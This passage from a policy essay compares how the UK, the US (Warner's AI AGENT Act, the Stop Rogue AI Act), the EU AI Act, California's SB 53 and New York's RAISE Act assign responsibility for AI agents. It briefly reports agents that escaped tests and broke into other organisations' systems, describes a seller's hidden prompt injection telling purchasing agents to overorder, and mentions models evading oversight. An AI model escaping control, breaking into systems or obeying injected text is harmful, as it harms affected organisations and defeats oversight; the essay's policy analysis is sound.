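There is a good case that responsibility should shift from the operator to the developer as an agent becomes more independent. Today's driver is liable for speeding. Under the Act, a user-in-charge will commit no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself, though he must still pay tolls and becomes liable again if he ignores a demand to take over. An agent's operator also loses influence as the agent does more alone. A clerk who approves each of the agent's orders for parts can catch a mistake, but if the agent buys parts alone for a month, much more depends on its training, which the operator cannot inspect or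 change.

Several organisations told the Law Commissions something similar. The insurer Aviva supported operator licences in the short term, but thought the government would need to reconsider them once private citizens could use driverless vehicles safely. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, wanted owning such a vehicle to be like owning any other. The Commissions kept the licence "at least initially". They expected driverless vehicles to appeal to people who cannot drive because of age or disability, and who might struggle to carry out technical duties.

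Yet the Act requires an operator licence only when the vehicle is at its most autonomous. Drivers do several jobs besides driving, such as checking that the load is secure, speaking to the ambulance crew and moving a broken-down car out of a junction. Somebody still has to do these jobs when there is no driver, however well the software drives.

AI agents also leave similar work for their operators. A better model might never order 4,000 seals instead of 400, but somebody still has to tell it that the manufacturer is about to discontinue the pump that uses them. Somebody also has to decide which accounts the agent may use, and cancel its card after a theft. These duties belong with the operator even if the developer or agent provider answers for mistakes in how the agent carries out its task.

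Rising autonomy weakens the case for making the operator watch the agent continuously. The Law Commissions noted that remote operators already report boredom and inattention, and someone watching an agent that rarely makes mistakes would probably be no more attentive. That strengthens the case for fixed limits like those brokers must apply, with enough staff to respond to the alarms when an agent reaches a limit.

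## The AI AGENT Act: a proposed US registry of agent providers

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed the AI AGENT Act, which covers AI agents that shop, post or manage accounts on someone's behalf. Whoever operates or offers such an agent would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The largest online platforms would have to admit registered agents and could turn away the rest. The proposal is much lighter than Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, which requires every vehicle to pass a government test first and to have a named company responsible for it.

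Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it, the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January.

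### Registration in return for access

The bill is mainly a competition measure. A platform with its own shopping assistant has a reason to keep rival assistants out. Senator Warner's bill would give users of large platforms the right to appoint their own agent, and platforms would have to maintain an interface that lets the agent act on the same terms as the user. The law professor Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who brings her own agent to the site. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her interests and not the company's.

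An agent may use this interface only if its provider has registered. The June text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), defines a "custodial user agent provider" as anyone who "operates or offers" such an agent. The definition expressly includes a person who runs an agent only for himself, so the registry would list some operators as well as the companies that sell agents.

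Suppose the pump manufacturer's American subsidiary buys some of its seals through Amazon. If it uses a vendor's purchasing agent, the vendor has to register, but if the subsidiary's own engineers built and run the agent, the subsidiary is the provider and has to register itself. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the introduced bill as based on the assumption that consumers will get their agents from other companies, and most of the duties fit that case better.

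### Getting on and off the register

The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or a private certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The draft is unclear about whether an agent could use the interface in the meantime. On the most natural reading it could, which would give a dishonest provider up to six months of access. But the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes the certifiers as a way to "accelerate pre-vetting", which suggests that he wants at least some checks done before agents get access.

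Certifiers would publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and reassess each provider periodically. A provider with a current certificate would be presumed to comply, and the FTC would need evidence to overcome that presumption. No single provider or platform could control a certifier or supply most of its revenue. A certifier could still earn all its income from ten vendors whose agents it certifies, which would give it a commercial reason not to be the strictest certifier.

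The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agent broke the duties. Repeated violations by an agent would count against its provider. The FTC could also seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so a fault that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost a provider $53 million. Fines of that size would deter an established software company but not a shell company.

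A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or other malicious activity, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards and exclude an agent that failed to meet them. The platform would then have to explain its decision to the FTC and the provider. The provider would have time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and could appeal.

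Platforms have almost the opposite incentives to telephone carriers. Carriers profit from every call, so the FCC has to forbid them to deal with unlisted companies. A platform that sells advertising or has its own assistant may be glad to refuse an outside agent. Warner's bill therefore only permits platforms to refuse unregistered agents, and much of it is about stopping them from refusing registered ones. Permission may not be enough if the platform profits from the agent. For example, a marketplace that takes a commission on each sale has little reason to turn away an unregistered agent that buys a lot.

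### Testing the duties

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards should behave like a fiduciary, as a lawyer or trustee must. The draft gives each agent five main duties:

- Loyalty: it must not benefit at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
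- Care: it must show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
- Privacy: it must protect the user's data and use it only for the service, never for advertising, profiling or sale.
- Records: it must record its actions in real time and show the user those records on request.
- Delegation: it must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific consent, and that second agent then has the same duties.

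In practice, the agent's provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies with these duties. The provider cannot avoid them through its terms of service. For instance, a vendor could not require the subsidiary to waive the duty of care as a condition of buying an agent.

The order for 4,000 seals instead of 400 would breach the duty of loyalty because it departs from the user's directions. It would probably also breach the duty of care. The vendor would be unlikely to lose its registration over one such mistake, since the Office of Senator Mark Warner expects deregistration to follow repeat violations.

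Loyalty is harder to judge when the agent makes a defensible choice. Suppose one seller offers the seals at $5.00 each and another at $5.40, and the more expensive seller pays the agent's vendor a commission. Warner's office would allow commissions as long as the agent does not put the user's interests second. If the agent buys 400 seals from the more expensive seller, the subsidiary pays $160 more. The agent may have chosen that seller for the commission, or because it inferred from earlier orders that the subsidiary cares about fast delivery. Goodman warns that a plausible but mistaken inference about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing.

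The rule on delegation would apply if the purchasing agent asked a freight company's agent to book a delivery. The subsidiary would have to specifically approve the delegation, and the freight company's agent would then owe the subsidiary the same duties. A vendor could apparently still divide the work among several of its own agents without that approval. A court might have to decide whether sending a request to a hosted model counts as delegation. It probably does not, because the agent's software carries out the action.

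The duties protect the user, which is a serious weakness because the law also covers people who run their own agents. A fraudster whose agent cheats sellers is both its provider and its user, so the agent can cheat them while staying loyal to him, following his directions and keeping his data private. Platforms could exclude the agent for repeated fraud, but the FTC can deregister him only for breaching the duties, and only the duty of care might cover harm to a seller. For now, Warner would address this through a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or honest mistakes.

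### Small platforms, deleted records and losses

The right of access and the accompanying duty to register apply only where a platform has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Few industrial suppliers are close to that size. If the subsidiary's agent orders bearings by email or through a specialist supplier's portal, nobody has to register it. The bill would also not cover an agent that deletes files inside a company. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the agents in that case had escaped from a developer's test and were not seeking a customer's delegated access.

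An agent could avoid the interface even on a large platform by controlling the customer's browser and clicking through the site as the customer would. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents of this type. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over one such agent, which shopped on Amazon from inside customers' accounts. A provider that finds registration burdensome can build its agent this way and risk a dispute with the platform.

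The duty to keep records has an exception for anything the user has told the agent to delete. This is reasonable as a privacy rule, because a shopping agent's log may reveal an illness or a pregnancy. But the user who deletes the log may be the person an investigator is looking for. A broker, by comparison, cannot erase its trading records at a customer's request. A better rule would let users delete the details but require the provider to keep a record of each action's time, platform and amount for perhaps a year.

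The bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The platform has confirmed that the agent is genuine and the hotel has held the room, but the user never agreed to the price. The firm adds that the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user.

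Sellers could also cause such losses deliberately through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. A dishonest seller might hide a line in its product page telling purchasing agents to order by the thousand. The subsidiary could then have a claim against the seller, the agent's vendor or both, but the register would only help it identify the vendor. Neither the draft nor Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill includes any requirement like the bond or safe assets required of a money transmitter.

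Some liability exists without the bill. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (October 2026) that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has been less willing to pursue toolmakers. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool. Together, these positions point towards holding the operator responsible.

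### Records of what an agent did, and why

Goodman's main practical objection is that the bill depends on technology that does not exist yet. She takes the bill to require reliable records of what an agent did and why. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but she points out that this reasoning does not reliably explain their behaviour. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to any one of them.

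The draft requires less than this, only "records of actions taken on the user's behalf", which software can already produce. A log can show that the agent viewed both offers at 10:02 and bought the more expensive seals at 10:03. It does not show whether the agent chose the seller for its delivery times or its commission, which makes the duty of loyalty hard for the FTC to enforce. The FTC could look for patterns instead. If the vendor's agents had made 10,000 purchases and chose the seller that paid commission far more often than price and delivery could explain, the FTC would have a reasonable case without knowing the reason for any single order.

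Goodman argues that a law can force the missing technology to develop if the institutions behind it are capable enough, and that Congress can do a good deal to develop standards and independent auditors. One precedent is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% before they knew how. Catalytic converters were in most new American cars by 1975, although Congress and regulators had to postpone the full standards. But inspectors could measure exhaust emissions, and nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent's stated reason was its real one. A legal deadline might therefore produce explanations that only look convincing. Progress on action logs, proof of identity and quick revocation seems much more likely.

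She also has doubts about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. An agency that decides which agents may enter the country's largest platforms could favour some companies and punish others. The appeal procedure would not necessarily prevent this, because appeals against a platform's refusal also go to the FTC.

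### A voluntary alternative

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from September 2026, deals with agents inside an organisation's own network. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) argues that most organisations cannot tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems, who built them or what they can access. An employee may have started one, or it may have come with another company's software.

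The bill from Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and stopping agents. NIST would have a year to do this, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The standards would cover a continuous inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies would have to apply them and the bill would push federal contractors to do the same.

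These standards would suit the risks of business agents better than Warner's duties do. If someone in the subsidiary's purchasing office connected an agent to the stock system without telling anyone, the agent should appear in the inventory but would not appear in the FTC's register. A tamper-proof log is also more useful to an investigator than one the user can erase. But a manufacturer that sells nothing to the government could ignore the standards, and suppliers would have no list to check before accepting its orders. The two bills would work better together if providers had to meet NIST's logging standard to stay on the FTC's register.

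### OpenClaw and the people who run their own agents

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that anyone can install on a home computer or a rented server. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025, and it spread quickly in late January 2026. The owner connects it to a hosted or open-weight model and gives it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp. It can read the owner's email, control a web browser and run commands on the machine. The owner is usually the operator, and there is no agent company between the owner and the platforms the agent uses.

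Many owners set it up badly. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, found more than 21,000 installations reachable from the public internet on 31 January. In February another security company, SecurityScorecard, counted over 135,000. Many installations asked for an access code, but the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found some control panels with no protection at all, where a visitor could read private configuration data and run commands. China's industry ministry warned on 5 February that poorly configured installations exposed their users to cyberattacks and data leaks.

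Under Warner's definition, every American who used OpenClaw through a large platform's interface would be a provider and have to register. If 135,000 people registered at once, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate 750 registrations a day to meet the 180-day deadline. The 135,000 figure is only a rough guide to the workload, because the scan behind it covered the whole world and missed every installation that its owner had secured. But the FCC struggles to keep even a list of some 11,000 carriers accurate, though those businesses have a commercial reason to stay on it.

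Most hobbyists would probably never register. OpenClaw can use an ordinary browser, so it does not need the official interface. Many owners would also not know that the law counted them as providers, and the FTC could hardly pursue them individually.

Registration would also have done little about the exposed control panels. An owner who leaves a panel open may well breach the duty to protect the user's data, but he is himself that user and the most likely victim. He would not have learned from registering that the panel was open. The project's maintainers could do more, because they could change the default settings and publish fixes for everyone. In late January they patched a flaw that could let an attacker take over an installation if its owner clicked on a malicious link, though each owner still had to install the patch.

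The maintainers might have to register as well, because they offer an agent and the draft has no exemption for open-source software. They would then have to take reasonable measures to ensure that thousands of agents complied, although they cannot see or switch off the agents. Warner could avoid this by adopting FinCEN's distinction between supplying software and running a service with it.

People who run one agent for themselves could register through the platforms they already use, which would be simpler and still provide most of the benefit. Large platforms usually already have their account holders' names and payment cards. When account holders delegate access to an agent, the platform could record this, and the FTC could treat the record as their registration. The FTC could then focus the register on vendors with many customers, where a review would do the most good.

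### Agents without a traceable owner

All of this assumes that someone can be held responsible for the agent. But a person could give an agent a crypto wallet, rent a server for it under a false name and then abandon the agent. If it earned enough to pay for the server, it could keep running for months with nobody to fine or deregister. The AI AGENT Act does not address this case, because it covers only agents that a user has expressly authorised, and an abandoned agent no longer has a user who could be held responsible.

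The economist Tyler Cowen and his co-author Pearson propose a capital requirement for agents with no owner. Such an agent would have to hold its own money, and businesses would enforce this by refusing to deal with agents that did not. Suppose an agent had to deposit $50,000 with a bank and could not withdraw it. A supplier that received an order for 4,000 seals at $5 each would check with the bank before shipping. If the agent failed to pay, the supplier would claim its $20,000 from the deposit.

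Another economist, James Broughel, has defended the idea, and it has an advantage over a register. Because the money is already deposited, the supplier does not need to find out who started the agent or win a case against someone abroad. However, a fixed deposit is easy to overcommit. If the agent placed the same order with ten suppliers on one day and paid none of them, their claims would total $200,000 against a $50,000 deposit, and each would recover a quarter of what it was owed. To prevent this, the bank would need to deduct every unpaid order from the amount available, much as a broker counts pending orders towards a customer's limit.

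Evasion is a bigger problem. An agent can pose as a human customer, pay a person to lend it a name and a bank account, or look for businesses that don't check. A server company paid in advance has no reason to ask about an agent's capital unless the law makes it share the cost of any harm. The requirement also doesn't protect victims of data theft or scam emails, since they never agreed to deal with the agent. The server company and the payment firm may be the only businesses that can refuse such an agent.

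A new form of company proposed in Delaware might give an agent a legal entity that can hold its capital and be sued.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and their co-author Wu have proposed identifiers for agents, which would help with tracing rather than compensation. Because anyone can copy a plain number, the agent would sign each request with a secret key, much as a carrier signs a call. The platform would then check the signature and the agent's status on a register. Warner's bill would supply part of this system by directing NIST to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for telling platforms immediately when a user withdraws consent.

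An abandoned agent could keep signing with a valid key, so identifiers would have to expire unless someone renewed them regularly. An agent without an identifier can still pretend to be a person. A supplier could treat a missing identifier as a warning only if nearly all honest agents carried one, and the bill gives them a reason to carry one on a few very large platforms.

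## Rules for model developers in the EU, California and New York

Senator Warner's bill would regulate whoever offers or runs an agent, but Congress has not passed it. The AI laws that the EU, California and New York have passed concentrate on the companies that train the most capable models. None of these laws requires a licence to train or sell a model, but developers must assess the risks, publish or file certain documents and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that build products from these models and companies that use those products, so it comes closest to covering everyone involved in an agent.

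### The layers of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. It defines a provider as whoever develops a model or AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer, which is close to an operator, is whoever uses a system under its own authority.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has some basic duties. The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

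If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". This risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread through the many products built on them. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it.

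*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how these rules apply to agents. Under the Code, a developer must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also test how the model answers single requests and how it behaves inside an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model or withhold it.

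The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, recruitment and the administration of justice. The provider must manage the risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

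The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. Suppose the pump manufacturer has a German subsidiary that uses an agent to screen job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the subsidiary will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person with the authority to oversee the agent. It will have to tell its workers' representatives, affected workers and applicants that it uses the agent, and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. If it finds that following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it will have to stop using the agent and tell the provider and the authorities. It will also have to report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

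The deployer's duties resemble the conditions of an operator licence, but nobody checks a private company before it starts using the system. The duties also depend heavily on the provider. The deployer monitors the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may miss a danger that the provider did not foresee. It has to keep only the logs under its own control, which may be very few if the agent runs on the vendor's servers.

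### When a deployer becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can take on the provider's duties. A deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, the German subsidiary might buy an agent to reorder seals and bearings, and a manager might then ask it to rank forty applications for a warehouse job. Recruitment is a high-risk area, unlike purchasing, so this one request could make the subsidiary the provider of a recruitment system, with duties written for software companies. The manager would probably not know that the request had this effect.

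The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the subsidiary comply by handing over technical documentation, disclosing the agent's known limitations and failures, and allowing access for testing. A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably do so, and a customer that ignored the restriction would then have obligations it could hardly meet alone.

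A vendor that sells an agent for any kind of office work has less protection. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not help if the vendor's other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

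The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It is less clear which changes to an agent meet this definition. Adding a payment tool or moving the agent to a new model might qualify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from a Brussels think tank, noted that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced AI, was still writing guidelines on this.

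According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that changes the model itself becomes a model provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations, a customer would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 to modify the model. A manufacturer that adapted an open-weight model using its past orders would use a tiny fraction of that.

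### Where agents fall between the layers

Most agents are AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they are not necessarily high-risk ones. The high-risk list depends on what an agent is for, although much of the danger depends on what it can access. For example, even when the high-risk rules take effect, Article 26 will not require the company to name a supervisor for the subsidiary's purchasing agent or keep its logs, yet a purchasing agent with a bank login could empty the company's account.

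The provider's duties can also be hard to apply to agents. High-risk systems must be accurate, which assumes somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is clearly correct. Accuracy is easy to measure when a purchasing agent orders 4,000 seals instead of 400, but not when it accepts a later delivery in return for a lower price.

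The EU also divides supervision between its AI Office and national authorities. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments published in July, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company made both the agent and its model. If an independent vendor built the agent, the AI Office supervises the model's developer and a national authority supervises the vendor. The German subsidiary would answer to a national authority in either case.

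A national authority that suspects a problem with an agent under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That may be reasonable for a legal investigation, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage now, whereas the subsidiary could cancel the agent's card the same day.

### What applies in December 2026

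The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were not ready.

| Who has the duties | Main duties | Apply from | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material | 2 August 2025 | Commission |
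| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025 | Commission |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, design for human oversight, proof of compliance | 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Usually national authorities |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following instructions, oversight, monitoring, logs, reports | Same dates | Usually national authorities |

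Systems already on the market by those dates will mostly stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. So a company that starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 could avoid the rules as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. The exemption seems unlikely to last long, since vendors change agents so often.

Ordinary deployers have few duties under the Act for now. They may not use AI for the practices it bans, and they must take steps to help their staff understand AI. Since August 2026, providers of systems that deal directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A purchasing agent that emails a supplier's sales clerk should therefore disclose that it is an AI system, though the clerk would still not learn who is responsible for it.

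On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, the Act's closest equivalent to revoking a developer's licence. The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks. Its staff is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates that only those 40 work on AI safety.

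### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first test of these powers is likely to involve OpenAI and Anthropic, because their agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to leading developers covered the security of their test environments, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

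Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, as well as models developed and used only for scientific research. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they happened during tests.

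Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The law's wording gives this view some support, because developers of the most advanced models must assess risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale or use, according to RGPD's *Article 55*. That word would have little effect if everything a developer did before release were exempt. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, although a court might not apply this to a test that reached the internet by accident. New tests of a model already on sale would also be difficult to exempt.

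Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a system into service internally, even if no customer ever uses it. On this view, an agent that writes code for the developer's engineers every day could be covered, but one in an early experiment would not be. The Commission also holds that a model can fall under the Act if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU.

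An operator licence would avoid much of this argument. A developer that runs an agent in a test is its operator, so the licence could cover the test whether or not the model was on the market, unless the legislature added a research exemption.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

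A large developer must publish a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with its reasons. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model. The state does not approve the framework, but a developer breaks the law if it doesn't do what its framework promises. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

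SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control. An agent that bankrupted the pump manufacturer would fall far below these thresholds.

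Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might well not have to report an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone.

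California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law about a company's internal use of its models. The framework must cover the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people who can tell whether a summary is accurate.

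New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops this ban and relies mostly on published frameworks and reports. It will take effect on 1 January 2027.

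The RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office for them within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the state's banks and licenses its money transmitters. Large developers must keep a statement on file there identifying their main owners, so the law includes a simple form of registration.

| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
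|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
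| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation. The American fines will matter mainly for the bad publicity they bring.

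Federal law could still override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a bill to replace them with a national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a bill as of early December 2026.

Colorado, by contrast, regulates deployers. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect, and a narrower replacement is due to start in January 2027. Companies that use automated systems to help decide who gets a job or a loan, for example, will have to tell the people affected, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a human review.

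### The case for regulating the company

The revenue test in the two state laws resembles a proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). They would apply the law to a company based on its size, measured for instance by its yearly spending on AI research or computing. The company's duties would cover its activities as a whole, rather than one model at a time.

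This approach suits an industry with few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems. A regulator could get to know each of them, which the FCC cannot do with its thousands of telephone carriers. Governments also have few people who understand these models, so it makes sense to assign them to a handful of laboratories instead of spreading them across every business that uses an agent.

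Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize thresholds based on training computation. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That autumn, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could improve greatly through a different kind of training and by working longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

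The operator can often pay for this extra working time. A purchasing agent that spends an hour comparing suppliers may be considerably more capable than the same agent limited to ten seconds, even with no further training. Both would fall on the same side of a threshold based on training.

Deciding which computation to count is also hard. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. Developers also use models to generate training material for other models, which takes additional computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder case of a regulated model that discovers a more efficient design. A successor built on that design might be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. This problem is more pressing now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

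Regulating the company would also cover dangers that are not properties of any model, such as an employee sabotaging the system that monitors the company's agents or selling a secret training method to a rival. A rule about one model's test results would not cover either.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly follow this approach, because a developer must exceed the computation threshold before its revenue matters. Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would avoid the heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a laboratory.

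### What the developer may not know

The main objection to relying on developers is that an agent's risk depends on its tools, its permissions and where it works. A model that can only read a supplier's catalogue can do little harm, but the same model can do a great deal if the pump manufacturer gives it a bank login. The developer may not know what access the customer has given it.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model developers cannot fully foresee the risks that arise from a particular combination of software, tools and surroundings. Anthropic's experiments with a vending machine support this conclusion. In 2025 the company asked its model Claude to run a small shop in its office. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who asked. An improved version with better oversight tools performed much better there. But at the offices of the *Wall Street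 Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Anthropic had trained the model and set up the shop, but its successful in-house test still did not show how the agent would perform with different customers. A developer whose model reaches the pump manufacturer through a separate vendor knows much less than Anthropic did.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of this objection. They argue against rules aimed at models because a system's abilities and risks come increasingly from the software around the model. The same reasoning counts against rules aimed only at developers whenever another company writes that software. They do not claim that AI regulation should cover only large developers.

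Some dangers, however, are better dealt with by the model's developer. A model that tends to deceive people will probably do so in thousands of different agents, and few operators could detect or correct this. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that one developer can block prohibited content more reliably than every agent builder can separately. But even an honest model can spend £20,000 on the wrong parts if its operator has set no limit.

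### How far outsiders can check a developer

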